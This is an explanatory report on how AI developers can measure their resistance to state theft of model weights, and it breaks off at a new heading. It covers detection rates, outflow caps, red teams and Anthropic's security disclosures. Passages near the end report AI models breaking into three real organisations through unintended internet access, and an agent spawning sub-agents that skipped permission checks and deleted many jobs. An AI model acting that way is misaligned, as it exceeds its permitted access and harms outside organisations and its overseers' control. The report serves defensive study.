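If a company knows that top-tier state attackers have targeted it three times, would certainly have discovered any theft, and knows of none, the chance that the next operation succeeds could still be as high as 63%, because three operations are so few.

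Imperfect detection loosens the bound. A company counts only the thefts it discovers, so the rule limits *s* × *d*, the chance that an attempt succeeds and is discovered. The bound on *s* alone becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). With 60 attempts and perfect detection, the chance of success would be at most 5%. If the company discovered only one theft in 20, the bound would rise to 100%, which is uninformative.

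The conclusion drawn from a record with no events also depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. Winkler and colleagues suppose that doctors expect the new dye to be about as risky as the old one and are 95% sure its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, they could be 95% sure the risk is below 0.11%. The rule of three gave a bound of 1.8% from the same data, about 16 times as high.

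The doctors had a reasonable basis for their starting belief because they knew the old dye's record. A developer could try to use the records of similar companies, but those also leave out undiscovered thefts. The developer would probably have to rely on expert judgements such as RAND's, and experts disagreed most about the highest levels of security. Two people who look at the same clean record may therefore still disagree almost as much as before.

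### How far ahead a clean record can predict

Engineers face a similar problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants, which must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what one can conclude from a test without failures. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, they find that after a period *t₀* without failure, the probability of a further period *t* without failure is

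t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. Critical aircraft systems are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have just an even chance of a billion hours without failure, such an observer would need to have watched the system run perfectly for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

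For a developer that has gone four years without a known theft, the formula gives an 80% chance of going one more year without one, a 50% chance of four more and a 29% chance of ten more. Someone who is much more confident must have other reasons, such as knowledge of how the defences work. Littlewood and Strigini likewise conclude that anyone who claims very high reliability after a short test must have believed in it strongly before the test.

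Those percentages concern only the next *known* theft, because the formula is for an observer who notices every failure. Engineers can usually tell when software crashes during a test, but secretly copying model weights doesn't cause a crash. A company that would never notice a theft can correctly predict another year without a known incident and still have its weights stolen.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisits their earlier argument and finds its main message still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, but the paper notes that other doubts then become more important, such as whether engineers can trust the mechanism that decides if each test has passed. A developer that collects more years without known incidents but doesn't check its monitoring has the same problem, because the monitoring may have missed incidents.

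The 1993 paper also warns that a forecast from past failures works only if future conditions resemble past ones. An operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. An AI developer's conditions can change quickly because a more capable model gives states a stronger reason to attack.

### Claims that nobody can refute

A sceptic can dismiss any clean record by arguing that a top-tier state would have left no trace. This may be true, but no number of further clean years could disprove it. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) examines arguments of this kind. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a break-in may still come later.

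Herley mentions using a simple six-character password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. That doesn't refute the claim that the password is insecure, because the claim sets no time limit and somebody could still guess the password tomorrow. No one can refute the claim that a longer password is *necessary* for security either, because that would require knowing that some short password will stay safe forever.

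Security requirements therefore tend to accumulate, because a newly discovered attack can justify a new measure, but no observation can show that an old one was unnecessary. A company has no reliable way to decide which of its measures matter most. If it accepts every unfalsifiable warning about state attackers, it may spend heavily on the wrong defences.

Herley recommends stating in advance the conditions under which a security measure should make an observable difference. These conditions need to be specific. No evidence can refute a claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because one can always say that past attackers weren't motivated enough. RAND's description of an OC5 operation is much more specific, but a company usually can't tell whether such an operation has targeted it.

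Herley's argument assumes that people recognise a bad outcome. That is reasonable for online banking, since customers notice missing money, but a company may not notice that its model weights have been stolen. This creates a problem for companies that are confident in their defences as well as for sceptics. One successful attack can normally refute the claim that a set of defences is *sufficient*, but if nobody discovers the attack, the company can go on making the claim.

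*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that people should improve security claims through counterexamples, much as scientists revise theories that fail a test. This works fairly well for ordinary software, because researchers find and publish flaws. Thefts that stay secret provide few counterexamples, so beliefs about resistance to top-tier states have less chance to improve.

If thefts are nearly impossible to detect, a clean record is almost no evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of theft either. If the detection probability is the same at every company, a clean year is at least as likely at a resistant company as at a vulnerable one (a likelihood ratio of at least 1), so the record favours resistance slightly or not at all.

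A clean record can count against a company if companies with better defences also tend to detect more of the thefts they suffer. Suppose that in one year a state attacks half of 1,000 resistant companies and half of 1,000 vulnerable ones. It steals from 50 resistant companies, 45 of which (90%) discover the theft, and from 450 vulnerable companies, only 18 of which (4%) do. A clean record is then slightly more common among the vulnerable companies, since 982 of them know of no theft, compared with 955 of the resistant ones. Anyone who counts a clean record against a real company should have evidence that its monitoring is poor.

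The dispute is easier to settle if the sceptic predicts something observable, for example that the security team won't notice within 30 days when authorised testers copy a large decoy file out of the network. If the team repeatedly notices such attempts, the sceptic should accept a higher detection probability. Otherwise, the company should stop presenting its clean record as evidence of safety.

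### When silence is informative

A clean record can be good evidence of safety when the company has tested its detection, knows that serious attempts took place, and faces roughly the same threat now as when it compiled the record.

A company can measure *d* instead of guessing it by testing its detection. The test has to resemble the theft in question, because catching a noisy intruder on office laptops is weak evidence that the company would catch an engineer who copies weights during normal work. The company also needs to test whether it keeps logs long enough, since espionage often lasts longer than 90 days.

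Knowing about attempted attacks matters because defences aren't tested if nobody attacks. A company might learn of an attempt by catching an intruder early, or from a government that has been watching the attacker. The attack on about 30 AI companies described in Anthropic's September 2026 report is unusually informative because the attacker was using Claude, so Anthropic could watch the attempts fail. But a criminal made these attempts over four days, so they are weak evidence about what a state could do in two years.

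Even when a company knows that an attack failed, the state behind it may have given up that route after an early setback and may succeed by another. The company can count the failed attempt as a success for its defences on the first route, but the operation may not be over.

The threat also has to be stable, because a record from quiet years may not apply to dangerous ones. Suppose a developer has gone five years without a known incident. In each of the first four, its models were of little interest and the chance of a top-tier attempt was 5%. In the fifth, it released a much more capable model, and the chance rose to 80%. If the developer would discover half of all thefts, and discoveries are independent from year to year, the first four years together have a likelihood ratio of 1.08 for resistance, compared with 1.5 for the fifth year alone.

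The most recent year is much more informative about the present danger, but its intrusions are the least likely to have been discovered yet. Waiting would improve the evidence about that year, but by then the developer might have an even more valuable model to protect.

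## What measurements would say more about resisting a state?

Good dashboard results and clean records are weak evidence that a company can stop a state from stealing its weights, because most vulnerable companies have them too. A more useful measurement would usually differ between companies that can resist a state and those that can't. The main candidates are built-in limits on theft, the price of a working attack, attacks by authorised testers, harmless planted intrusions, and estimates from experts or intelligence agencies.

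### Limits that apply to every attacker

With a bandwidth cap like the one in the SL5 draft, anyone who copies the weights out over the network needs at least

copying time = size of the weights / permitted outflow

For weights that take up 1 terabyte, the times are:

| Permitted outflow | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days |

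These times are the same for a lone amateur and for a thousand-person state operation.

The calculation assumes that the cap still works after an intruder has taken over the computers behind it, which is a good reason to build the cap into separate hardware. It also assumes that nobody takes the weights out another way, for example by removing a drive or recruiting an employee with access to them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that thieves can also shorten the copying time by compressing the weights.

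Slowing down the copying helps only if somebody notices it before it finishes. Suppose the company's monitoring has a 2% chance of detecting the copying on any given day. A thief who needs 28 hours has a 98% chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs 116 days has only a 10% chance.

The company has to add up the outflow from every exit. Suppose it has ten network links, caps nine of them at 0.1 megabytes a second and forgets the tenth, which carries 10 megabytes a second. A dashboard would show 90% coverage, but a thief could copy a terabyte in about 25 hours. With all ten links capped, it would take 12 days. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls Anthropic's own caps preliminary and notes that introducing them forced the company to learn how data leaves its systems.

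The cap must also be high enough to let customers' answers through. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a group of servers that produces 25,000 tokens a second sends out 0.1 megabytes a second, and a hundred such groups send out 10 megabytes a second. An intruder who controlled all their connections could in theory get a terabyte out in 28 hours, although customers would notice if their answers stopped arriving.

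Similar limits apply to people. Suppose that a state has a 1% chance of recruiting any given employee, independently of the others. The chance that it recruits enough people to reach the weights depends on how many have access and whether one of them can act alone:

| Employees with access | One person can act alone | Two must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.1% |

The 1% figure is probably too low for an OC5 operation, because RAND estimates that such an operation would have a high chance of planting a spy among job applicants. A recruited employee might also trick a colleague into approving a request. But the comparison shows why the number of people who can access the weights without anyone else's approval is a better indicator than the share of staff who passed a phishing test.

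Limits like these are better evidence than a good dashboard as long as few vulnerable companies have them. If 90% of resistant companies and 20% of vulnerable ones had a copying time above 100 days, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5, and learning that a company had such a copying time would raise the probability that it is resistant from 5% to 19%. The copying time should come from a test in which staff with full control of a server try to send out a large dummy file as fast as they can, because a configuration file shows only the intended cap.

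### The price of a working attack

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by what it would cost to break. A company could estimate that cost by publicly offering a reward for a new way in and raising it until somebody claims it. If nobody claims the reward at $900,000 but somebody does at $1 million, finding a way in probably costs roughly that much.

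Offering a reward for flaws works as a measurement only if enough capable people are looking and would rather claim the reward than sell to someone else. Apple announced in October 2025 that it would pay $2 million, before bonuses, for a set of flaws that could do what the most advanced spyware does. The year before, Crowdfense, a company that buys flaws for resale to governments, had advertised $5 million to $7 million for ways into an iPhone. An unclaimed reward from Apple is therefore weak evidence that nobody has found such flaws, since the finder might have sold them for more.

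The price of an attack can show which companies criminals can afford to rob, but most prices are well within an OC5 operation's budget. A reward would have to approach $1 billion to show resistance to such an operation, and no company is likely to offer that much.

Even the market price of a flaw overstates what a state pays for each operation, since the state can use the same flaw more than once. Reward programmes also leave out the cost of bribing an engineer or tampering with equipment on its way to the company, since no company would invite the public to try these methods. One of them may be the state's cheapest way in.

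A low price is still informative. If somebody claims a $50,000 reward for a route to the weights, a crime syndicate or any state could have afforded that route. A falling price for attacks on the same system would also be a useful warning that AI or a new technique has made it easier to break.

### Imitation attacks

If a red team of authorised testers reaches a company's weights, the company can't resist a state, because a state could do everything the testers did. Closing the route they used would remove that weakness, but there may be others.

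If the testers fail, the company has resisted only people with the testers' time and skills. Ten testers working for four weeks put in less than one person-year, while a thousand people working for three years put in 3,000, almost 4,000 times as much. Even in a longer test, the testers couldn't lawfully threaten an employee, tap private phones or tamper with a supplier's products without the supplier's consent.

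Suppose that a company has a 5% chance of being resistant, and that 95% of resistant companies and 60% of vulnerable ones would pass a four-week test. A pass would raise the probability that the company is resistant to only about 8%, while a failure would lower it to about 0.7%.

The US military has published results from many such tests. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews tests of American weapon systems from 2012 to 2017. Newser recounts that the attacker in one test guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and that two testers in another got into a weapon system within an hour. According to Lawfare's *Summary*, testers routinely found flaws that could endanger a mission, even though the officials in charge believed their systems were secure.

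The red teams found weaknesses that the officials' own assessments had missed. GAO called the tests "limited in scope and sophistication", which makes the failures more serious, because a state would have had better methods. GAO also considered the known flaws a small sample of the problem because testers had not examined every system, according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018).

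For fiscal 2018, the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic tests of military equipment, reported that red teams had more difficulty breaching the military's networks than before. Its assessment used 50 cybersecurity tests with military commands and services and nearly 70 other events, according to MeriTalk. But DOT&E estimated that these improvements were not outpacing the capabilities of potential adversaries (Edwards, 2019, *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*). A network can therefore become harder for the same red team to breach without becoming more resistant to a state, if the state improves just as quickly.

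The results also depend on how good the testers are. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies, including cyber warfare. In its chapter on test resources for fiscal 2025, DOT&E again called for investment in recruiting and keeping skilled people in fields such as cyberspace operations. If a red team loses its best people, its targets may appear more secure even though their defences haven't changed.

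AI can let testers cover more attack routes in the same few weeks. In June 2026, a US official said that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems during a test with US intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The Next Web (2026) describes the result as a demonstration of speed, not evidence that anyone had breached those systems. States can also use AI, so testers won't necessarily catch up.

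*AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), recommends standards for red teams that imitate top-tier attackers. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for the paper ranked these standards second among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-team tests to AI companies, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. A common standard would still make results easier to compare, because a company can say it passed a red-team test whether two people worked on it for a week or thirty people worked on it for a year.

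### The Cathedral test at Anthropic

A 2026 test at Anthropic shows that a single result can leave a lot of room for interpretation. On 26 October, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that four former staffers of the Department of Government Efficiency, a now-defunct US government body, had founded Cathedral months earlier.

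The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. Cathedral said the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and internal messages about advanced models.

Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral's researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they had not reached its source code or model weights. Anthropic also said the researchers had first tried for several days to break into its own software and failed. According to the company, its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it shut off the access the same day.

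Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating what the findings meant for national security and of breaking the testing programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Each company had something to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic depends on its customers' trust.

Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside software connected to a company's systems is a risk everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

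A startup got into those business systems within hours, and the two companies agree on enough of the facts to conclude that the systems could not have kept out a state. The test is much weaker evidence about the weights. The public accounts don't establish whether the researchers tried to reach them, so they may have failed to do so because Anthropic kept the weights well separated from those systems, or they may simply have stopped. Internal messages could also help a state plan its next step, as stolen emails helped the intruders at Microsoft reach source code.

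The evidence about Anthropic's monitoring is incomplete too. "Some of the activity" could mean most of what the agents did or very little of it. To calculate a detection rate, Anthropic would need a complete record of the agents' actions, including those its monitoring missed. The dispute over what Cathedral disclosed therefore matters for measurement as well as for the programme's rules.

### Planted intrusions

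A company can get that complete record by planting harmless intrusions itself. An authorised tester might copy a large decoy file, log in to a test account from an unusual place or install a harmless program that behaves like a backdoor. The tester writes down what they did and when, but doesn't tell the analysts on duty. The share of these intrusions that the analysts discover is an estimate of *d*, the detection probability that the value of a clean record depends on.

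A small number of trials leaves a wide margin of error:

| Planted intrusions discovered | Estimate of *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69–100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |

These intervals assume that the trials are independent and have the same chance of discovery. For ten discoveries out of ten, the lower end is the value of *d* at which ten in a row would have a 2.5% chance. Solving *d*¹⁰ = 0.025 gives 69%.

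A company that discovered eight of ten planted intrusions can't tell whether *d* is closer to 44% or 97%. In the earlier example where a state attacks every company, a year without a known theft has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 if *d* is 44%, and 7.1 if *d* is 97%.

Planted tests can contradict a favourable routine figure, as they did in US airport security. Screeners at US airports found 2,212 guns in carry-on bags in 2014, a record at the time. The next year, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The 95% interval for the screeners' detection rate is about 1% to 12%, so 70 trials were enough to show that screening was poor against these testers. The number of guns found could not show this, because nobody knew how many the screeners had missed.

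AI companies have also run a test of this kind by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that two of them said they had not noticed, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. With no detections in two known cases, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 0 to 84%, so the sample is far too small to give a useful estimate. The cases do confirm that some organisations learn of an intrusion only because the intruder's owner tells them.

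Planted intrusions should have a deadline for being found, because a late discovery may not save the weights. If a thief can copy the weights in 28 hours, noticing on the third day is too late, but if copying takes 116 days, the thief would have less than 3% of the data by then. The company should therefore count only discoveries made before a copy would be complete.

An average can also hide a failure to detect one kind of attack. Suppose a company detects 18 of 20 planted intrusions, and the two it misses are the only ones in which an authorised engineer copied files during normal work. Its overall score is 90%, but it has detected none of the intrusions that most resemble the work of a recruited insider. Goodhart's law applies here too, since a team rewarded for its score may learn to recognise the testers' habits instead of getting better at detecting unfamiliar attackers.

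Testers can plant only intrusions that use methods they know about. A top-tier state will probably use some they don't, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high for an OC5 operation. A low rate is more informative, because a company that misses most of its own planted intrusions has little reason to expect to notice a state's.

### Estimates from experts

Nobody can test how a company would withstand a ten-year effort to recruit its insiders or a technique that only one government knows. For such threats, a company has to rely on estimates. Structured expert judgement is a set of methods for collecting estimates so that they are easier to check.

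The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one of the best-known methods for combining experts' estimates. Each expert gives a range for the unknown quantity and for each of a set of test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts score well if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as they should, which is nine times in ten for 90% ranges. The organisers then give more weight to the experts with better scores.

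The method has a reasonable record in other fields. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 expert panels in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017) and found that weighting experts by their scores usually gave better estimates than weighting them equally. RAND's scores for attacks on AI companies are rough midpoints of opinion and don't use this weighting.

Suitable test questions are hard to find because few OC5 operations have a publicly known outcome. A company could ask its experts whether a red team will reach a certain server within two weeks, or how many of the next 20 planted intrusions the analysts will discover. It would get the answers within months. But someone who predicts red-team results well may still be wrong about a state that has many more people and can break the law.

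The experts also need to study the company itself. If they see only its certificates and patching record, their estimates will mostly repeat the dashboard metrics, and resistant and vulnerable companies will get similar scores. Experts who can examine the network design and the list of people with access are more likely to tell them apart. Experts with direct knowledge of state methods may be unable to explain their reasoning because the details are secret.

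An average can hide disagreement about the most important questions. If one expert gives an OC5 operation a 10% chance of success and another gives it 80%, the average is 45%, which neither of them believes. Managers should see both estimates and the assumptions that explain the difference. For example, if the experts disagree about whether the outflow cap would survive a full takeover of the servers, the company can test the cap.

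### Intelligence from governments

An intelligence agency can learn about an attack by watching the attacker, even if the victim notices nothing. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had hacked into the network of a Russian group in 2014 and warned the Americans about its attacks. The group was then usually called Cozy Bear, and Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard.

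Intelligence of this kind is rarely complete. The same Russian service's SolarWinds operation still went unnoticed for about nine months.

A warning is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen its weights. Suppose also that an agency would learn of 30% of such thefts and would wrongly report a theft at 2% of companies that had not suffered one. A warning would then raise the probability of theft to 79%, while silence would lower it only to 15%. If the agency withheld half of its correct warnings to protect its sources, silence would lower it only to 18%.

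Intelligence about failed attempts would also be valuable because it would show that a state had tested the company's defences. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports as the second-highest priority in AI security, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified intelligence with AI companies, which face state threats that no company can handle alone.

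### How the measurements compare

The most useful evidence of resistance to theft over a network is probably a long copying time combined with a high rate of discovery within that time. A larger budget doesn't let an attacker copy faster if the cap on transfer speed holds, and the company can test both figures without waiting for a real attack. Assessing resistance to theft by insiders or through tampered equipment depends more on access limits, expert estimates and intelligence.

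| Measurement | What it measures | Where it is most useful | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outflow caps and access limits | The least time, or the fewest people, that a theft requires | Any attacker who uses the route they limit | The company forgets an exit, the cap breaks or the thief uses another route |
| Price of a working attack | The cost of finding a way in | Amateurs, professionals and crime syndicates | A state can afford almost any price and reuse its tools |
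| Imitation attacks | Whether testers with known time and skills succeed | Attackers about as capable as the testers; a breach also shows weakness against stronger ones | Testers have too little time or skill, or the law rules out the likeliest route |
| Planted intrusions | The chance of discovering certain methods in time | Attackers who use similar methods | There are too few trials, or a state uses methods the testers don't know |
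| Expert estimates | The chance that an attack succeeds, including by methods nobody can test | Top-tier states, if the experts know both the company and the attacker | Few known outcomes exist to show which experts are right |
| Government intelligence | Attempts and thefts that an agency observes | States that the agency watches closely | The agency misses the operation or keeps quiet about it |

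## What do AI developers and regulators now say about state attackers?

OpenAI and Anthropic remain highly vulnerable to state hackers, according to security reviews that the Financial Times described on 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 (SL3) of RAND's five security levels, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 is the first level meant to stop state services.

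Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and accounts of it differ slightly. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts the companies "at or below" level 3 in the article but below it in the summary. The difference matters for judging their defences against criminals, but neither rating gives reason to expect them to stop even a standard operation by a leading state service.

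On 2 December, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threatened widely used encryption. According to Mehta, US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic both had software that could break certain encryption standards. States might therefore want to steal this research as well as the companies' model weights.

### What an outside review can establish

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Such access matters more for confirming that a company has reached a RAND level than for ruling that level out. Each level is a cumulative list of measures, so a reviewer must check all of them to confirm it but needs to find only one missing to rule it out.

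Public documents are sometimes enough to show that a developer hasn't reached a security level. SL5 requires all weights except those in use for customers to stay on an isolated network. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that it had built a prototype of highly secured working environments and planned to move some systems into isolation in the near future. Anthropic therefore hasn't reached SL5.

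It is harder to tell from outside whether a company has reached SL3. Reviewers will rate a company too low if they don't know about a secret control, and too high if they don't know that some staff are exempt from a control. Such exemptions may exist, since Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work in May 2025. Anthropic's objection is therefore a good reason to trust the rating less, but it doesn't suggest that the true level is higher.

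Full access would settle most of these questions, but it wouldn't show how long a state would need to steal the weights, because checking that a control exists doesn't test it against an attack.

### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's own reports are better evidence about states than the leaked ratings. The company protects its most capable models under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two standards are separate and cover different attackers. Anthropic has described the scope of ASL-3 security in three reports:

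| Report | Attackers in scope | Attackers out of scope | Reason for leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, insiders without access to the weights, and untargeted attacks by states | States that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access | Anthropic expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm these groups could do |
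| February 2026 | Most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders | Largely the same groups | Stopping them would take more investment in security than Anthropic had achieved |
| August 2026 | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | States that use novel chains of zero-days, and sophisticated insiders | No frontier developer can stop them, including Anthropic |

Anthropic excludes almost the same attackers as before, but its reason has changed. Its 2025 policy implied that the company didn't need to stop states, because a stolen model would be of little use to them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, instead acknowledged that the company couldn't yet stop them. The first reason was likely to weaken as models became more useful to states.

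Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them, including an ordinary engineer with no training in espionage. The people a state would most like to recruit are therefore outside the scope of ASL-3, whereas RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders. Anthropic's target is lower than RAND's on this point, which fits a rating of "at or just below" level 3.

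Anthropic claims protection only within these limits, though its defences may also stop some attackers outside them. A company also has a reason to promise little, since this helps it avoid accusations of breaking a promise. But customers and regulators would prefer to hear that the weights are safe, so Anthropic had little to gain from inventing this weakness. Its statement that it can't reliably stop a targeted state operation therefore deserves more trust than a claim that it could. Its view of other developers is weaker evidence, since it can't inspect their systems and benefits if people believe that no competitor does better.

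*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the third report, lists three reasons why Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. First, the company is adding computing power at several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. Second, AI is improving faster than defences, so attackers become more capable. Third, Anthropic is blocking the alternatives to stealing the weights, which makes theft relatively more attractive. These alternatives include training a rival model on large numbers of Claude's answers, called distillation, and using Claude through accounts that hide who is behind them.

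### The ten controls

Anthropic's February and August reports list the same ten notable controls on access to the weights. The last column below suggests a figure that would help an outsider judge each one.

| Control | What it does | A figure that would show its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow limits | Slow down copying from sensitive systems | Hours needed to copy all the weights |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access | Number of people who can avoid it |
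| Approved software only | Blocks unapproved programs on staff devices | Share of planted programs that still run |
| Hardware login keys | Make fake login pages much less useful | Number of accounts that work without a key |
| Device authorisation | Admits only approved company devices | Number of devices that can reach the weights |
| Storage restrictions | Stop anyone from saving weights outside the protected area | Stray copies found in a search |
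| Hourly login | Makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | Data a thief could copy in an hour |
| Network segmentation | Separates sensitive systems from others | Share of red-team attempts that cross over |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | Share of planted intrusions found in time |
| Location rules | Refuse sensitive requests from unapproved networks | Success rate of tests with stolen credentials |

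Some of these controls strengthen one another. If an outflow limit allows one megabyte a second and logins expire after an hour, a thief who takes over a privileged account can copy 3.6 gigabytes, less than 0.4% of a terabyte, before having to log in again. Without the outflow limit, the thief might copy far more in that hour.

An engineer working for a state would satisfy five of the ten controls in ordinary work, because they use approved software on an approved device, have a hardware key, can log in every hour and work from an approved location. The controls most likely to stop them are two-party approval, outflow limits, storage restrictions and monitoring. Network segmentation would help only if the engineer needed to reach a system their job doesn't involve. This helps explain why Anthropic puts insiders with access in the same category as states.

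Neither list covers how well the controls work. The February list had one redaction, next to two-party approval. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. It has a good reason for secrecy, since a thief could use a description of the weak points. But a reader of the public list can't tell whether a caveat is minor or leaves the weights exposed, and so can't assume that all ten controls work.

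Anthropic's May 2025 report gave one routine security metric, the share of staff working in security or related roles. It was 5.2%, and the company had expected to need 5–10%. The report also listed four certificates from outside auditors and more than 100 new security controls. A company could have all of this and still be unable to stop a state from stealing from it within a month.

Anthropic does publish detection rates for a different threat, misbehaviour by its own AI models. Its February report described tests of an AI monitor that looks for harmful actions in records of the models' work. The monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, and all five real records that staff had edited to include a harmful action. With only five edited records, the true detection rate for such records could be as low as 48%. These results don't show whether the company would notice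 a foreign spy, but it could run and report similar tests for human intruders.

### Incidents that monitoring missed

Several incidents in the August report give some idea of how well Anthropic notices problems. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks and, for about two of them, had given access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

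The contractors could use the models but didn't reach the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of receiving a tip. That would look like an excellent response time on a security dashboard, but it excludes the weeks before the tip, when a thief with access to the weights would have had plenty of time to copy them.

In another incident, an employee gave an AI agent a task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Monitoring didn't cover the employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the deletion, which a spy would have been careful to avoid.

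In a third failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations with its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from logging conversations they would have flagged, so the lack of flags was no evidence that everything was fine. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

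The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during a test. This access let them attack the three real organisations mentioned earlier, and Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a review of past tests.

These cases weaken any argument that Anthropic's weights must be safe because the company knows of no theft. However, none involved a state, and few resemble a theft of weights. Anthropic also chose to disclose them, so they don't show that its monitoring is worse than that of a company that discloses less.

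### Anthropic's plans

In its roadmap, Anthropic sets a target of 1 July 2027 for a broad improvement in security and aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of key improvements. A majority is an odd measure of success because, as the roadmap also notes, security depends on the weakest link. A state can look for a way in through the weaknesses that remain.

Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to have AI systems search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This could raise the chance of detecting an insider if the records cover the incidents that its monitoring currently misses.

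Isolating the weights will take longer. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype, mostly to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, but had not focused on the physical security that such an environment would need. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting staff access, all of which could slow model development.

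Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, months before its deadline for the broad improvement in security. The SL5 Task Force doesn't expect companies to be able to adopt SL5 until 2028 or 2029. If both forecasts are right, for a year or more the weights will be extremely valuable and no developer will have defences designed for an OC5 operation.

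Anthropic also reported in October that it had met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" ahead of schedule. The goal concerned an automated system for finding ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, but it did not attempt to break into Anthropic's network, so the result isn't evidence that the company's model weights are secure.

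Anthropic says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers adapt.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

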